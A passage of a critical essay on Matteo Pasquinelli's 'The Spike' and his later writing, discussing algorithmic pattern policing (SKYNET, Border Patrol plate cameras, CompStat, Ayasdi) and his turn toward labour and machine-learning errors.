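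When so many people are scored, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. According to the slides, one version that missed half of the real couriers wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of everyone else, which over 55 million people is 99,000 false alarms. An improved version cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 people. Suppose, generously, that the 55 million included 2,000 real couriers and that each version found 1,000 of them. Then one in a hundred people flagged by the first version would be a courier, and fewer than one in five flagged by the improved version. The improved version might be useful for drawing up a list for analysts to investigate, but using it to choose whom to kill would be monstrous.

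It is disputed whether anyone used SKYNET in the second way. Pasquinelli relies on an *Ars Technica* article that says thousands of innocent people "may have been mislabelled", "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". He quotes those words, but only after stating as fact that wedding guests died through "a miscomputation". SKYNET covered Pakistan's phone network, so it cannot account for a strike in Yemen. Its best-known false alarm, the Al Jazeera bureau chief Ahmad Zaidan, was not killed. The leaked material shows that the NSA built and tested such a classifier, but no published record connects one of its scores to a particular strike.

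"The Spike" calls such errors apophenia. The artist and writer Hito Steyerl published an essay on the same idea, *A Sea of Data: Apophenia and Pattern (Mis-)Recognition*, in e-flux (2016), in the month the Berlin exhibition opened. Steyerl asks who gets to separate signal from noise. She borrows a story from the philosopher Jacques Rancière about ancient Greece, where the sounds made by wealthy local men counted as speech and those made by women, slaves and foreigners counted as noise. On this view, the problem starts when someone decides whose lives deserve close attention, before any program misinterprets the data.

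This fits SKYNET better than Pasquinelli's picture of a mirage. Zaidan was a reporter who interviewed militants, so his travel and phone calls did somewhat resemble a courier's. The NSA found a real pattern but misinterpreted it, and anyone who knew Zaidan's job could have corrected the mistake.

### Suspicious journeys and a European ban

The US Border Patrol's surveillance of motorists is the current practice closest to the essay's thesis. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency was monitoring drivers across the country with licence-plate cameras, many of them far from the border. An algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they are going and which route they took. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, and the officers find an ordinary reason to do so, such as speeding or a missed turn signal.

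In this case, software does treat a person's movements as grounds for suspicion, and the driver has no rule to read or contest. "Do not spike" would be sensible advice, but drivers can't find out what counts as a spike. As with ADAMS, though, an institution is still in charge. A federal agency decides which journeys interest it, and the traffic code provides the pretext for the stop.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban is aimed at systems like Chicago's heat list. The word "solely" narrows it considerably, and the Act expressly allows software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places, like PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban. The Act also exempts systems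 used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not prohibit a European ADAMS or SKYNET.

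## How did Pasquinelli's account change after 2016?

"The Spike" named a pattern police but gave it almost no history. Pasquinelli supplied that history in the 2017 chapter *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, which quotes the essay. After that he wrote less about the police and more about how machine learning fails and whose work it copies.

The chapter's title adapts *arcana imperii*, the Roman phrase for secrets of state. Pasquinelli takes the phrase from Foucault, who noted that European states long kept their statistics secret. Pasquinelli thinks Foucault overlooked what happened after the Second World War, when the institutions that counted people acquired computers. He argues that the data centres of large companies now hold the secrets that state statisticians once kept.

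### Jack Maple's crayons

In the late 1980s Jack Maple, an officer in New York's transit police, covered 55 feet of wall with maps of the subway that he called "Charts of the Future". He marked every violent crime, robbery and grand larceny in crayon and separated the solved cases from the unsolved. The New York Police Department later applied the idea to the whole city in a system called CompStat. Its 76 precincts faxed their figures to headquarters each day, staff laid acetate sheets over a map, and senior commanders met every week to study the results.

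Pasquinelli presents this as the birth of the pattern police, and PredPol as a more computable version of the same idea. He is not strict about the date, since he also mentions a French system from the 1970s and a 1975 New York prototype that mapped part of Harlem in typewriter symbols.

The history partly supports his case, because police were looking for patterns long before machine learning. But in CompStat, commanders decided which offences to count, compared patterns of crimes and arrests, and chose the response. The maps showed where crime clustered. They did not calculate how a normal person behaves or identify anyone who behaved differently, so CompStat is a convincing ancestor of PredPol but not of ADAMS.

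Pasquinelli also reports that the city's crime index fell by 12 per cent in 1994 and that people credited Maple's method. He warns in a footnote that such statistics are easy to manipulate. Crime was also falling in many other American cities in those years, so the drop is weak evidence that the maps reduced crime.

### Ayasdi and the shape of data

The chapter's other new example is Ayasdi, a DARPA-funded software company that sold topological data analysis, a way of drawing the overall shape of a dataset. Its software built on an algorithm called Mapper. An analyst chooses how to measure the similarity of two records and picks a "lens", which gives each record a number, such as its distance from the rest. The program divides the range of those numbers into overlapping bands, groups similar records within each band, and draws a dot for each group. It joins two dots whenever their groups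 share a record. If one band runs from 0 to 10 and the next from 8 to 18, a card payment that scores 9 falls into both and can link a group in one to a group in the other.

In the finished drawing, Pasquinelli sees a possible new norm wherever the links are dense, and spikes and anomalies at the edges. This picture is much closer to the landscape described in "The Spike" than anything in PredPol is. His most cheerful example comes from basketball, where Ayasdi's analysis replaced the five traditional positions with 13 that no coach had defined. However, an analyst who changed the lens or the width of the bands could get a different number, and a coach would still have to decide whether the new positions were useful.

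Ayasdi's method is unsupervised: it searches for structure without labelled examples, so it should be the most likely case of norms arising purely from below. But Pasquinelli concedes that old norms in the data influence the new ones, and this applies to unsupervised learning too. The concession is in some tension with his statement soon afterwards that nobody validates the new norm from above. A hospital's records, for instance, contain only the conditions that its doctors thought worth recording, and an algorithm that regroups the patients cannot recover what the doctors left out.

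In the chapter, Pasquinelli also claims that the mathematics of power and the mathematics of capital have merged, so that one calculation now serves both police and profit. His evidence is that Ayasdi advertised the same technique for "optimizing yield performance" in factories and for "detecting malware attacks". This shows only that the technique has many uses. People who use it can apply different norms to the groups they find. A retailer who finds an unusual group of customers may want more of them, while a security agency that finds an unusual group of travellers may want to stop them.

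### The condividual and the ultranormal

The 2016 essay ended with a command to its readers to spike. In the 2017 chapter, Pasquinelli drops the command and develops the idea behind it. He complains that critics have focused on the breaking-up of individuals and neglected the "condividual", which he now describes as an "invisible community of workers, migrants, and citizens yet to emerge". He also writes of "a new ultranormal behavior", where the essay had a new pattern beyond the normal.

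He again proposes data activism, now with the stated aims of social justice, human rights and equal access to education and welfare. He cites DATACTIVE, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, and the anthropologist Diane Nelson, whose work on the Guatemalan genocide describes how people there struggled to count and to be counted. He does not specify a dataset for activists to build or an organization to run it.

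Under this proposal, for example, 500 delivery riders might pool their pay records and discover that the app offers less for the same trip to riders who rarely refuse work. No rider could have seen this alone, and together they could act on it. The Markup's reporters did something similar when they analysed PredPol's forecasts, although they exposed a pattern in the software's behaviour rather than in a new community.

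Pasquinelli's description fits a gang of card thieves as well as it fits the riders' discovery. The chapter reproduces an Ayasdi diagram for detecting credit card fraud, and a fraud ring's pattern also appears only when someone combines many people's transactions. Since Pasquinelli defines the abnormal and the ultranormal as two views of the same thing, no one can tell from the data which one a given spike is. Someone has to answer the ordinary political and moral question of whom the group helps and whom it harms.

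Canguilhem, whom the essay had cited, could have supplied part of an answer. In *The Normal and the Pathological* he argued that a healthy organism can set itself new norms when its surroundings change, while a sick one can cope with only a narrow range of conditions. By analogy, a new collective pattern would be worth defending if it expanded what people could do. That would favor the riders over the thieves, provided the effects on the thieves' victims were included. However, Canguilhem was wary of treating a society as an organism, and the 2017 chapter does not use his work.

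### From norms to errors

Pasquinelli's interests were shifting before the chapter appeared. In September 2016, six months after the exhibition opened, he published *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*. He uses "encephalization", a biologist's term for the evolution of larger brains, to describe how capital gathers human intelligence into machines. He calls machine intelligence "sociomorphic" because it copies social relations rather than the workings of a brain.

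An unequal society therefore produces unequal machines. "The Spike" had argued that computation reinforces patterns of gender, race and class. Here Pasquinelli goes further and compares computation to a distorting mirror. People feed their prejudices to algorithms, which "warp them further". His evidence is that the New York Police Department acknowledged class and racial bias in its crime-predicting algorithms at a conference in March 2016, and that a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter began posting fascist rants. Neither example shows that the software made an existing prejudice worse.

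By 2019 Pasquinelli was cataloguing the errors that machine learning makes. In the 2016 essay he had blamed apophenia on paranoid agencies, but now he treated it as a fault of the model as well. He also noticed that people neutralise their accents so that a call centre's software will recognise their speech. This is a better everyday example of "do not spike" than the cautious search-engine user of 2016, because the speaker finds out at once which behaviour the machine rejects.

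A year later he published a large annotated diagram of machine learning with Vladan Joler, who teaches new media at the University of Novi Sad. They called it the Nooscope, an instrument for looking at knowledge. In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) repeat that the institutional norm has become a computational one, but they identify a different danger. They argue that machine learning cannot recognise a "unique anomaly" that appears for the first time, such as a new joke or an unfamiliar object on the road, because a model built from old data imposes old categories on the present. They call this failure the "undetection of the new".

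At first sight this contradicts "The Spike". A system that cannot detect the new seems unfit to govern by hunting for anomalies.

The contradiction shrinks once we distinguish classifiers from anomaly detectors. A typical classifier has a fixed list of categories. If those are pedestrians, cars and plastic bags, and a kangaroo hops into the road, the classifier still has to divide its confidence among the three. An anomaly detector has no such list and flags whatever is far enough from the cases in its data, so the kangaroo may well set it off. The detector doesn't identify what it flags. A security agency can still use it because officers will identify what was flagged, though they may get it badly wrong.

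The 2020 argument is therefore sound for many classifiers but too broad for machine learning as a whole. The ADAMS prototype found kinds of staged misconduct that its developers had never imagined. But detectors can detect novelty only in what they measure, so software that counts messages would miss an employee who starts smuggling out documents on paper. Pasquinelli and Joler also maintain that machine learning can create only within the boundaries of its training data, but later systems have made that claim outdated.

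The two works still disagree about resistance. In 2016 the anomaly was conspicuous and the authorities hunted it, but in 2020 it escapes them, and an "unruly subject or anomalous event" marks the point where the software can no longer classify or control. "The Spike" doubted that obfuscation could work for long, while Pasquinelli and Joler write warmly about it. They admire HyperFace, a textile by the artist Adam Harvey that makes software detect faces where there are none, and they compare an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it to a clog thrown into a machine. These are acts of sabotage by people who know how a particular model works, and they do not resemble the birth of a new collective life promised at the end of "The Spike."

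### Labour and "The Eye of the Master"

*The Nooscope manifested* also shifts the focus from the people whom data describe to the people whose work the data record. Badly paid workers label images, often in poorer countries, and a set of road pictures captures what drivers do with their eyes. Pasquinelli and Joler conclude that the source of machine intelligence is the division of labour. In Pasquinelli's earlier account, the anomaly was a person who stood out in phone records. He and Joler now write that the anomaly that always remains to be computed is the "disorganisation of labour", or a workforce that does not run as planned.

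The thesis of Pasquinelli's 2023 book, *The Eye of the Master*, is that AI imitates the intelligence of labour and social relations rather than biological intelligence, according to El Salto's interview with him, *El problema de la IA no tiene que ver con la inteligencia* (2024). He had made the same point in 2016 with the word "sociomorphic". The book is a social history of AI, and its title recalls his 2014 talk on the eye of the algorithm. Pattern recognition remains central to his account. The chapter list in the AI Skeptics Reading Group's *The Eye of the Master (Part II reflections)* (2026) includes "The Automation of Pattern Recognition" and a chapter on the Perceptron, a 1957 machine that learned to recognise simple letters. No chapter title in that half of the book mentions police, norms or anomalies.

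Pasquinelli returns to norms in a later essay, *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*. He stresses that the Perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, was a psychologist who borrowed his statistics from psychometrics, the discipline behind IQ tests, which Pasquinelli describes as "a project for calculating the 'norm' and controlling deviations from the norm". In 1919 the American psychologist Lewis Terman matched IQ scores to classes of worker, assigning people who scored 75 or below to unskilled labour. On Pasquinelli's account, AI continues this sorting by separating people whose skills a machine can replace from people whose skills it cannot. Removing racial and gender bias from a model would not end the sorting, because a model that treated every group fairly could still rank mental work above manual work.

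Here Pasquinelli says that the power to normalise has passed from the scientific institutions of the state to "technological monopolies". This account is more defensible than the one in "The Spike", because a monopoly is an institution with owners and interests. It also removes much of the contrast between institutional and computational norms.

Pasquinelli's treatment of anomalies is less convincing. He describes AI as a model of the average human being, "purged of extremes and anomalous behaviour", whereas the pattern police he described in 2016 searched for extremes and anomalies. Schwerzmann's point about outliers counts against the newer description, because engineers keep rare cases to improve a large model's predictions. A language model can also imitate an eccentric writer as well as a typical one if prompted to. Pasquinelli's OECD example is stronger. The OECD compared ChatGPT's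 performance with that of 15-year-olds on its international school tests, so officials were using the model as a standard for children, regardless of what the model had averaged.

Labour remains Pasquinelli's main subject. In *Vectors for Workers* (2025), a prize lecture in London, he discussed models of automation and autonomy. He still draws on Foucault in *Machine, organism and language* (2026), but to compare the three ideas he considers central to the making of AI.

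### Who took up "The Spike"?

Few other scholars are on record as engaging with "The Spike" itself. *Community as a Vague Operator* (2022), a critique of the algorithms that sort networks into groups, discusses anomaly detection and quotes DARPA's plans for ADAMS, but it cites Pasquinelli's 2015 talk rather than the essay. Even Pasquinelli and Joler include the 2017 chapter in their references but not the essay. Limited access may be part of the reason, since the university repository lists the essay's PDF as unavailable.

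Markelj and Celis Bueno take a different view of the same change in *Vectoral Agents* (2025). They also start from Deleuze's dividuals, and Celis Bueno had adopted the term "metadata society" ten years earlier, but they argue that modulation no longer sets up a scale from normal to abnormal. A platform may rate a user as 31 per cent male and 69 per cent female, and one click on an advert may move the figures to 30 and 70. The platform adjusts the feed without correcting the user, and the company earns money either way.

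Pasquinelli's later account describes an online feed better than "The Spike" does, since a platform can profit from odd behaviour as easily as from ordinary behaviour, but it does not describe the US Border Patrol's algorithm, which flags motorists for unusual routes.
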